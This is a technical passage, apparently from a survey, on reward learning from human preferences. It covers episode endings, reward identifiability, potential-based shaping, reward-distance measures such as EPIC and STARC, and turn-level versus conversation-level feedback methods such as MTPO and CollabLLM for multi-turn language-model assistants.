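Shifting the rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because a policy still gains by continuing for as long as it can find steps that score above average. They avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. When a simulated robot fell over, its episode continued, and the reward model had to learn from the comparisons that falling was bad. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended.

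The rule for ending an episode reveals part of the task. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, gives two standard exercises as examples, balancing a pole and driving a car up a mountain. An episode ends when the pole falls or the car reaches the top, so a system only has to learn whether the reward per step is positive or negative. An algorithm that happens to be biased toward the correct sign can therefore appear effective. For this reason, the library by default blocks its reward-learning algorithms from training on episodes of variable length.

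Conversations are hard to fit into this scheme because users leave when they like. Developers can instead pad finished episodes with empty steps that always earn zero. Raters may then compare a segment of three real turns with one that has a single real turn and two empty steps, so a constant added to the reward for every real turn no longer cancels. The rater has to judge whether it was better to continue or to have finished, which supplies the missing information. In 2023 tests by Knox and colleagues, padding moved the highest score in each state closer to its correct value of zero, though not all the way. They warn that a bias towards or against ending still appears frequently.

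Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing it at zero. According to the library's documentation, this removes the formula's bias but lets every algorithm exploit the information in the ending equally well. That is a serious problem for a benchmark, but it matters less to someone building a support assistant, because the way a conversation ends is legitimate evidence about how it went.

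Another way to fix the zero point is to ask some questions that aren't comparisons. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each response has an average score and a spread, and comparisons determine neither the zero point nor the scale. Judgements of whether a response exceeds each of two fixed thresholds determine both, because they give two equations for the two unknowns. The method addresses single responses, but in a conversation a natural threshold would be whether the next turn was worth having.

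### Rankings without magnitudes

Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a return of 0, or a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. If the prize is 11, the risky action has an expected return of 0.5 and is the better choice. If the prize is 9, its expected return is −0.5 and the safe action is better. A rater who always prefers the higher partial return ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases: winning, then playing safe, then losing. So even a complete and error-free ranking of outcomes doesn't show which action the agent should take.

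Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper has a second, deterministic counterexample. A conversational version might have an assistant choose, after a mistake, between ending the conversation at once, for a reward of −10, and repairing the damage over two turns. Repair is better if the reward for each repair turn is −4, but ending is better if it is −6. In both cases a single repair turn ranks above ending the conversation, so rankings of single turns can't determine which option is better.

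Inconsistent raters, surprisingly, provide more information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in partial return:

$$\log \frac{P(\xi^1 \succ \xi^2)}{1 - P(\xi^1 \succ \xi^2)} = \sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t$$

How often people choose the better segment therefore shows how much better it is. But if one segment is much better, people almost always choose it. A rater would prefer winning to playing safe 99.998% of the time with a prize of 11 and 99.988% of the time with a prize of 9, and telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers. If all amounts were ten times smaller, the rates would be 75% and 71%, and about 500 answers would be enough. Real datasets rarely repeat a pair that often, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

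The argument also depends on why people answer inconsistently. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds of a preference as the reward difference times the rater's attention, plus a default leaning unrelated to reward. A 75% preference could then mean a reward gap of 1.1 judged with full attention, a gap of 2.2 judged with half attention, or no gap and a default leaning of 1.1. The paper proves that neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can separate these explanations without further assumptions. The problem seems especially relevant to long conversations, where a weak preference may mean that two transcripts were about equally good or that one contained a serious error on a page many raters skimmed.

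The regret model is identifiable even when the ratings contain no noise. When the prize is 11, taking the risk has zero regret whether the agent wins or loses, and playing safe has positive regret, so the comparisons favor the best action. To judge by regret, however, the rater must know the odds and the size of the prize, and so has in effect already done the calculation that the reward model would otherwise have to support.

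### The missing discount factor

If a segment has only one step, its discounted partial return is $\gamma^0 r_0 = r_0$, whatever the discount factor. One-step comparisons, which chat models usually learn from, therefore contain no information about how much later rewards should count.

Suppose a support assistant solves half of all problems by answering at once and 80% by asking a question first. If a solved problem gives a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.5 for answering and $0.8\gamma$ for asking, because the reward comes a turn later. Asking is better only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.625. People could rate any number of single turns, and determine the reward for a solved problem exactly, without revealing whether their own $\gamma$ is above 0.625.

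Two-step segments can help identify the discount factor if raters discount within a segment. Someone who compares a reward of 1 followed by 0 with a reward of 0 followed by 1 prefers the earlier reward with probability $\sigma(1-\gamma)$, which is 50% for $\gamma = 1$ and 62% for $\gamma = 0.5$. The usual formula for segments has no discount factor, so it excludes this effect. Regret includes discounted future value even for a single step, so Knox and colleagues' proof also covers an unknown discount factor.

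### Potential-based shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add bonus rewards to make a task easier to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer is to give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to pay the policy for the change in potential:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

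Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, shaping lowers the return of every complete episode from $s_0$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$. Comparisons between such episodes stay the same, and so do the optimal policies.

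The rewards for individual steps can change a great deal. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if its final program works, with no discounting, and the potential is a rough estimate of its chance of success. The estimate starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.5 after the first turn. After the second turn it is 0.9 in a successful episode and 0.1 in a failed one.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Return |
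|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, shaped reward | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Failure, original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, shaped reward | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The two trajectories' returns differ by 1 under both rewards, so both predict that a rater prefers the successful one 73% of the time. But only the shaped reward assigns credit and blame to particular turns.

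Bonuses that don't come from a potential function are riskier. If an agent earns a bonus for progress but isn't penalized for losing ground, it can collect extra reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing its work. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward design to such bonuses. Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds exactly zero reward around any loop, so it can't create an incentive to repeat the loop.

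Adding a constant reward to every step can change the best policy when episodes can end. In a task that never ends and has a discount factor below 1, adding $c$ to every step is the same as shaping with the potential $c/(\gamma - 1)$ in every state, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, that potential is −1. Shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. But when episodes can end, the potential must be zero after the end, so the constant no longer counts as shaping.

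Comparisons of shorter segments can reveal shaping, because without discounting it adds $\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0)$ to a segment's partial return, and segments differ in where they start and end. This works only if we know that raters judge by partial return. Suppose that every action has a certain result and there is no discounting, and take the optimal value $V^*$ as the potential. The shaped partial return is then

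$$\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0) = -\,\text{regret}(\xi)$$

A person who judges by regret under the original reward makes exactly the same choices as a person who judges by partial return under the shaped one, so no set of segment comparisons can show which way a person is judging. Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so this ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a good policy. It does matter to a developer who inspects the reward at turn 3 to learn what people value at that turn, because that number may partly be a prediction of later rewards.

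### A general account of the ambiguity

These examples are special cases of a theory by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they work out which reward functions even unlimited data could not distinguish. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all of those functions give the same result. The table gives their main results for trajectories, assuming that people judge by return and that the discount factor is known.

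| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Only rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps that no trajectory can reach |
| Error-free rankings of segments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
| Error-free rankings of whole trajectories | At least shaping, scale and rewards for unreachable steps |
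| Preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | Shaping, scale and rewards for unreachable steps |

The first row is consistent with the problem of the constant because Skalse and colleagues let people compare segments of different lengths, including a single step with an empty segment. The empty segment has a return of zero, so this comparison fixes the zero point.

If the aim is an optimal policy in the same environment, the ambiguity is harmless for every row except the error-free rankings, which don't determine which risky action is better. These results are best cases, because real datasets are finite, nobody knows the exact form of people's errors, and developers rarely ask raters to compare a turn with nothing. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same approach to tasks with several objectives, where a comparison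 has four possible answers. It first finds the rewards that would produce the same answers, then examines what a developer can still guarantee.

### When the environment changes

Two reward functions that have the same best policy today may have different ones after a software update or with a different group of users. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system learns that C is better than B. The system still goes to A, so the error goes unnoticed. If A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the worst of the three.

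Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. In the earlier example, the command succeeds half the time, and the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A reward of −9 for success and 10 for failure has the same average, 0.5, so the two rewards give every action the same expected return in this environment. After an update that makes the command always succeed, the true reward for running it is 1 and the other reward is −9.

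They prove that this freedom is essentially unlimited. For any choice of average rewards for the actions whose next-state probabilities the update changes, some reward function that was equivalent before the update gives those averages after it. The theorem applies to all data that depend only on the expected returns of actions, including expert demonstrations.

Once luck is removed, judgements by regret also fall into this class, because running the command has the same regret whether it succeeds or fails. Someone who compares outcomes by partial return will prefer the success, which rules out the reward of −9. Judging decisions identifies the best action in the current environment even from error-free rankings, but judging outcomes gives a reward that is more likely to remain correct if the environment changes. This is another reason to collect both kinds of judgement, as Hatgis-Kessell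 and colleagues suggested.

The theorem doesn't apply to a reward that depends only on the state and action, but the problem remains. Such a reward would give the command 0.5 both before and after the update, which is too low once the command always works. Shaping is safer in this respect because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

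### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Since shaped and rescaled rewards can look very different and still be equivalent, subtracting one reward function from another is a poor test of similarity. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores these harmless differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

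$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. Shaping lowers both the reward for a step and the average reward for leaving the same state by that state's potential, so subtracting the average removes the potential. A similar cancellation removes the potential of the next state. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of steps and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

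A small distance limits how much return a policy can lose by being optimal for the wrong reward, even in a new environment. But the limit depends on whether the sample includes the steps that the optimal policies take. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" for a simulated maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

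| | Reward learned from comparisons | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true reward, steps from random behaviour | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| Distance, steps from an expert | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| Distance, steps from a mixture of the two | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| True return of a policy trained on the reward | −5.6 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. When judged on random or expert behaviour alone, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons did, although Mirage led to far worse behaviour. Only the mixture of random and expert behaviour visited the spot often enough to reveal Mirage's error. The learned reward also still worked when the researchers moved the maze's wall, but a program with access to the true reward had supplied its comparisons.

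EPIC draws states independently, so a learned reward model has to score steps that could never occur, such as a question about taxes followed by the transcript of a chess lesson. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the model's scores are inaccurate so far from its training data. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses only next states that the environment could produce, but it requires knowledge of how the environment behaves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem that a sample may contain only a few of the possible steps.

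*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only in how they spread the same average across possible next states, as with the command above. Its distances bound the worst possible loss of return from above and below, so that loss is small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. EPIC can't offer the lower bound because it is meant to work for any environment, including those where actions make no difference. But a STARC distance holds only for one known environment, so two rewards at distance zero could still rank policies differently after the command's success rate changes.

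All of these methods need a second reward function for comparison, and the true one is unknown outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, reasoning that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be right. This would reveal accidents of training, such as an arbitrary bonus for replies to angry users, but not a mistake that the models share because they learned from the same raters.

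## Judging single turns or whole conversations

Developers can ask raters to compare two candidate replies to the same unfinished conversation, which gives turn-level feedback, or two finished conversations that began with the same request, which gives conversation-level feedback. Turn-level feedback is still in use. For example, the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a spoken dialogue model, describes a reward model that compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same dialogue history.

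The two methods can disagree about a clarifying question. Suppose a user asks for a one-page report on Mercury and is equally likely to mean the planet or the Roman god. A report is worth 1 if it covers the right subject and 0 otherwise. If the assistant writes the report at once, it is right half the time, so answering is worth 0.5 on average. If it asks first, it then writes the right report, but asking takes some of the user's time, which subtracts 0.1, so asking is worth 0.9.

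A rater who sees only the next reply may still prefer the complete page, especially if they interpret "Mercury" as the assistant did.

### The right label depends on the policy

As with the support assistant, asking is a mistake if the assistant uses the reply poorly. If it ignores the clarification and picks a subject at random, asking is worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. In general, if the assistant writes the right report with probability $q$ after the reply, asking is worth $q - 0.1$, which beats answering at once only if $q$ is above 0.6.

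| After the user's clarification, the assistant is right | Value of asking | Value of answering at once | Correct turn-level label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.9 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 60% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 50% of the time (ignores it) | 0.4 | 0.5 | Answer |

The rater compares the same two replies in every row, so even a careful reading of them can't determine the correct label. The label can also go out of date if training teaches the assistant to use clarifications, so a comparison that was correct in the first week may be wrong in the third.

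A model can learn to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and still answer badly. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on conversations about financial tables. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never asked for clarification on ambiguous questions. Afterwards, they did so on 71% and 68% of them. When they asked, their final answers were right only 18% and 28% of the time, perhaps partly because they had asked the wrong thing. This doesn't mean they should have answered at once, since the questions were hard and a direct guess would often have failed too.

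Zhang and colleagues labelled clarifying questions by simulating the later turns, and found signs that such labels adapt to the model's abilities. They compared their model's decisions about when to ask with those of a separate predictor. The predictor agreed with people more often about which questions were ambiguous (59.0% against 53.7%), but using its decisions gave slightly worse answers (an F1 of 23.9 against 24.3). They attribute this to their own model not asking about an ambiguous question when it couldn't use the reply. The difference in F1 is small, but its direction is consistent with the Mercury example.

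### Finished conversations include luck

A rater who reads two finished conversations doesn't have to predict how the assistant will use a clarification, but the outcomes being compared depend partly on chance. For the assistant that always uses clarifications correctly, a conversation with the question always scores 0.9, while one without it is equally likely to score 1 or 0. A rater who never makes a mistake will prefer a direct answer that happens to be right to the question, and the question to a direct answer that happens to be wrong. Asking therefore wins half the time, although its average score is 0.9 and the average for answering directly is only 0.5. A turn-level rater who knew these averages would choose the question every time.

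If raters err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, conversation-level data can still show the true difference. Raters prefer the question to a wrong direct answer 71% of the time and to a right one 48% of the time. A reward model fitted to these rates can assign about 0.9 to the question, 0 to the wrong answer and 1 to the right one, up to an added constant. Reinforcement learning then averages the rewards over the outcomes, which puts asking ahead by 0.4. An algorithm that only tries to win comparisons would get a much weaker signal, because asking wins 59% of them.

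### A policy that no rival beats

Algorithms that optimize for winning comparisons have the different advantage of not needing a score for each conversation. Scores force preferences to be transitive, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines to mean that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C.

Real preferences may be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Psychologists have long disputed whether a single person's preferences are cyclic, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that a group's average preferences can be, even if each member's are consistent. Suppose three students rank three ways of teaching a topic.

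| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | Lecture | Discussion | Exercises |
| Student 2 | Discussion | Exercises | Lecture |
| Student 3 | Exercises | Lecture | Discussion |

Two out of three students prefer the lecture to the discussion, two out of three prefer the discussion to the exercises, and two out of three prefer the exercises to the lecture. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because the lecture would need a higher score than itself. With equal numbers of each comparison, a fitted reward model gives all three the same score. A policy that always lectures then scores as well as any other, although two out of three students prefer the exercises.

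The alternative is to look for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers a conversation produced by $\pi$ to one produced by $\pi'$. The formula describes a game in which each player chooses a policy and tries to win the comparison. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same equilibrium policy, which wins at least 50% of comparisons against every rival. In the example, this policy picks each way of teaching a third of the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study this objective for whole trajectories.

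Win rates don't measure how much better the winner is, so they can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the assistant in the Mercury example is right 95% of the time after a clarification. Asking is now worth 0.85. With an error-free rater, asking beats answering directly only if the clarified report is right and the direct answer would have been wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of pairs. The Nash policy would therefore answer at once and score 0.35 less per request. Munos and colleagues show that maximising the score and winning comparisons can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. They treat this as a weakness of scores, but it is a weakness of win rates when outcomes differ greatly in size, as they do here.

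### Multi-turn preference optimisation

Shani and colleagues extended the Nash objective from single replies to conversations with multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). Its preference model takes two finished conversations with the same opening request and returns the probability that a rater prefers the first. Averaging this probability over the conversations that policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ produce gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$.

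Each player also pays the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, so the game becomes

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the divergences cover whole trajectories. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

A preference between two finished conversations doesn't show how to improve the reply at turn 3. In ordinary reinforcement learning the function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ does this, by giving the expected return after an action. MTPO replaces the return with the chance of winning:

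$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[P(s_{\text{end}} \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{h \ge t} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})[s_h] \;\Big|\; s_t, a_t\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ takes action $a_t$ and finishes the conversation, reaching the final state $s_{\text{end}}$. The first term is the probability that a rater prefers this conversation to one by the rival policy $\pi'$, and the sum is the drift penalty from turn $t$ onward.

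The first policy continues from the current state $s_t$, while the rival starts again from the opening request. Suppose the assistant has already asked which Mercury the user means. If the rival also started after the question, any drawback of asking would affect both conversations equally and cancel out. A rival that starts from the opening request may never ask, so the comparison takes that drawback into account. Shani and colleagues explain more generally that the best policy must beat all others, including those that never reach the current state.

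They also prove that the difference between two policies' results against the same rival is a sum of differences at individual states, measured with this $Q$. An algorithm can therefore improve the policy state by state and still make progress in the whole game. In round $k$, MTPO makes the current policy its own rival and updates it as follows:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_k(a \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;\exp\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi_k,\pi_k}(s,a)\big)$$

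The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The first factor pulls the policy towards the reference model, the second keeps it close to its current form, and the third gives more weight to actions that tend to win.

Suppose both the reference model and the current policy ask about Mercury half the time and always use the user's reply correctly. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, so asking beats answering in 59% of comparisons. Against a policy that also asks half the time, asking wins with probability about 0.55, the average of 50% and 59%, and answering wins with probability about 0.45. With $\eta = 1$, one update raises the probability of asking from 50% to about 52%.

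If the learning rate falls at the right speed, the policy converges to the equilibrium $\pi^\star$ for the penalised game:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \frac{32\,T\,B^2}{\beta^2 (k+1)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns and $B$ is a bound on the size of $Q$. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, not just to an average of all policies so far, which would be awkward to deploy. But the guarantee's bound is loose. With ten turns, $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, it drops to 1 only after about 32,000 updates. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm knows $Q$ exactly and can update every state separately.

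A language model can do neither, so the practical version is an approximation. For each opening request, it samples two conversations from the current policy, and a previously trained preference model compares them. A second network estimates the value of each turn, and an ordinary policy-gradient step replaces the exact update. A variant called MTPO-τ calculates $Q$ for a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

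Replacing the probability of winning with a learned reward for the final state turns the same algorithm into multi-turn RLHF. It then converges to the policy that maximises that reward minus the drift penalty. The two methods can be compared fairly because they differ only in what they maximise.

### Teachers, students and car dealers

In the main experiment by Shani and colleagues, a teacher explains a topic to a student in conversation. Students differ in how they like to learn, for example through lectures or hands-on activities, and the teacher doesn't know a student's preference in advance. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and judged pairs of them by written criteria for a good lesson. Smaller models trained on the conversations then played both roles. The experiment involved no human users or raters, so it measures how well each method did by Gemini's judgments.

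The single-turn methods learned from pairs of teacher replies at the same point in a lesson. In one baseline, the judge saw only the two replies and their context, and had to consider their effect on the whole conversation. In the other, the researchers continued the lesson after each reply, had the judge compare the two finished lessons, and labelled the reply that led to the preferred lesson as the better one.

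The policies were T5 models, which were small even for 2024. In this table, "single-turn RLHF" refers to the first baseline. Each figure comes from 1,000 conversations per method.

| Gemini Ultra's preference | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

Conversation-level feedback did better at both model sizes, though only narrowly with the smaller model. A separate comparison, with the smaller Flan-T5 XL as judge, included the second baseline. This baseline's labels reflected what happened later in the lesson, yet its RLHF policy beat the first baseline's only 48.5% of the time. Multi-turn RLHF beat it in 59% of comparisons. One explanation from Shani and colleagues is that the continuations came from the policy as it was before training, so the labels became wrong as the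 policy changed. The Mercury example has the same problem when the assistant learns to use clarifications.

Single-turn labels also hurt performance more under the Nash objective than under the RLHF objective. With the first baseline's labels, the Nash policy won only 37% of comparisons with the RLHF policy. Shani and colleagues suggest that the Nash policy moved further from the reference model while optimizing for an inaccurate preference model.

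The second environment was a simulated car dealership, where the reward was the sale price. When feedback came directly from the true price, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 58.4 and MTPO averaged 57.1, although MTPO saw only comparisons. When it came from a model fitted to comparisons, multi-turn RLHF averaged 53.2 and MTPO averaged 58.6. The 95% confidence intervals were at most ±0.3.

The car-dealer result makes MTPO's success harder to interpret. Preferences based on price can't be cyclic, and the researchers generated the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, so a scalar reward could represent them exactly. MTPO still did better with learned feedback. Shani and colleagues suggest that a model that compares two conversations directly may generalise better than one that scores each separately. If so, that could also explain some or all of MTPO's lead in the teaching task, where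 nobody checked whether Gemini's preferences were cyclic.

### Other multi-turn preference methods

Xiong and colleagues' multi-turn version of direct preference optimisation, M-DPO, trains the policy on pairs of trajectories and collects new pairs between rounds of training. Direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), which Shi and colleagues proposed for language agents in 2024, learns from a fixed dataset. Both still need labels showing which of two whole trajectories is better.

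Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, keep the Nash objective but collect a preference after every turn. At turn $h$, a rater compares the two conversations so far, and each policy tries to maximise its total over all turns:

$$\sum_{h} P\big([s_h, a_h] \succ [s'_h, a'_h]\big)$$

They argue that this gives more information about which steps were good. Their optimistic algorithm, OMPO, also needs fewer updates in theory. The number needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium is proportional to $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for earlier methods. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that is 100 updates instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

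The sum brings back the problem with clarifying questions, because the first comparison is again between a full report and a question. It can also favor a policy that is ahead early but loses in the end. A policy that wins 80% of comparisons after each of the first three turns and none after the fourth scores 2.4 out of 4, while its rival scores 1.6, even though the rival's finished conversations are always better.

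### Why turn-level labels remain attractive

Cost is the most obvious reason to judge single turns rather than whole conversations. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls human comparisons of long conversations prohibitively expensive, since two conversations may differ subtly at many points. It notes that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and conversations that differ only in the last turn. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) likewise considers whole-conversation comparisons impractical in many cases.

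Turn-level labels may also be more reliable when the judge is a model. For *InterMT* (2025), Chen, Hong and colleagues had people rate both single turns and whole conversations in dialogues that mix text and images. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and noticeably less often on whole conversations. Reward models trained on turn-level preferences also captured human judgements better than those trained on preferences about whole conversations. But what a model learned from whole conversations transferred more easily to single turns than the reverse. Chen and colleagues think this is because people's overall preferences are more stable. These results don't show which labels would train a better assistant.

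In some tasks, averaging the scores of single turns may give nearly the same result as scoring the whole conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used a language model to score the safety of mental-health chatbots, both for each exchange and for the whole conversation. The average exchange score closely tracked the conversation score. This is plausible if most unsafe conversations contain replies that are unsafe on their own. The paper notes, however, that scoring each exchange separately can't show how earlier messages change its meaning. For instance, a list of nearby bridges is harmless to a tourist but dangerous to someone who mentioned suicide ten messages earlier.

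Raters can also label single turns without waiting for a distant outcome. A student's exam may be months away, and a customer who got a bad answer may never return. Raters who judge whole conversations still face some of this problem, because the transcript may end before the consequences appear.

The user's next message is an intermediate source of evidence. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a score based on that reaction to a reward for the final outcome. The gains were concentrated in telecom support tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the telecom gain disappeared when the researchers randomised whether reactions counted as positive or negative, so the content of the reactions mattered. Other methods learn a score for every turn. In one maths-tutoring example from *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM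 Interaction* (2026), the first turn, which resolved an ambiguity, came to rank highest.

### Comparisons with newer models and real users

Li and colleagues tested whether a reward model judges conversations better if its training pairs differ at many turns. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate pairs of conversations in which one assistant secretly received altered instructions that made each of its replies worse. They added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. Another model then wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and the reward model picked one.

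Gemini preferred the resulting conversations to those picked by a reward model trained without the extra data, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates. But Gemini had also written the extra training pairs. The worse assistant in these pairs was worse at every turn, so they contain no examples like the clarifying question, where a reply that looks worse now makes the conversation better later.

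Jiang and colleagues tested delayed benefits more directly, in six negotiation games between two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B. After each round of conversations, they trained a model to predict the final result from the conversation so far and the next reply. They then used this prediction as the reward for ordinary single-turn training. In the Mercury example, the model would predict about 0.9 for asking a clarifying question if the current assistant uses clarifications, and 0.4 if it ignores them. If the assistant had changed, retraining in the next round would correct these predictions. The most relevant baseline treated each turn as a separate problem, with a discount factor of 0.

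| Negotiation | Before training | Each turn separately | Turns scored by predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a used item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Terms of a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

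The figures are average discounted returns on new scenarios, over three training runs. Looking ahead made little difference when price was the only issue. It helped more in most of the games with several issues. In two of them (the division of books, hats and balls, and the job offer), the trained policy learned to concede things it valued less in exchange for things it valued more. In the joint project, it mainly learned to reach acceptable proposals faster. The camping game is an exception, and the number of issues doesn't explain why. The rewards came from the terms of the deal, not from human judgements, so the experiment shows the benefit of looking ahead but not whether raters can provide the information needed to do it.

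*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which includes a study with real people, scores a reply by continuing the conversation with a simulated user for a few turns and then judging the result. In a coding example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply made several unstated assumptions and gave complete but wrong code, and the other asked about the user's needs. A model that judged immediate helpfulness scored the code higher, but the reply with the question scored much higher when the method looked two or three turns ahead. In simulated document editing, policies trained with these look-ahead rewards also did better than policies trained on three kinds of immediate reward.

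In CollabLLM's user study, 201 people each wrote a document with help from one of three assistants: the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask more questions, or CollabLLM, which was trained from it. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% relative to the base model. Its ratings rose later in the conversation, while the base model's fell. This is good evidence that the trained assistant was more useful, but weaker evidence about which kind of feedback works better, because neither of the other assistants had extra training on single-turn rewards. A direct test would train one model on people's turn-level labels and a copy on their conversation-level labels, then let new users try both. No such study seems to exist.

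CollabLLM also asked for clarification too often in some situations. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the base model, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant in the user study complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given it.

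## Dividing credit for an episode among its turns

The result of a long episode doesn't show which turns caused it. Working that out is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem in language models, calls it the core bottleneck.

The simplest approach gives every turn the same credit. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every turn in that attempt. It therefore discourages a good turn in a failed attempt as strongly as the turn that caused the failure. Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAPO* that if all attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

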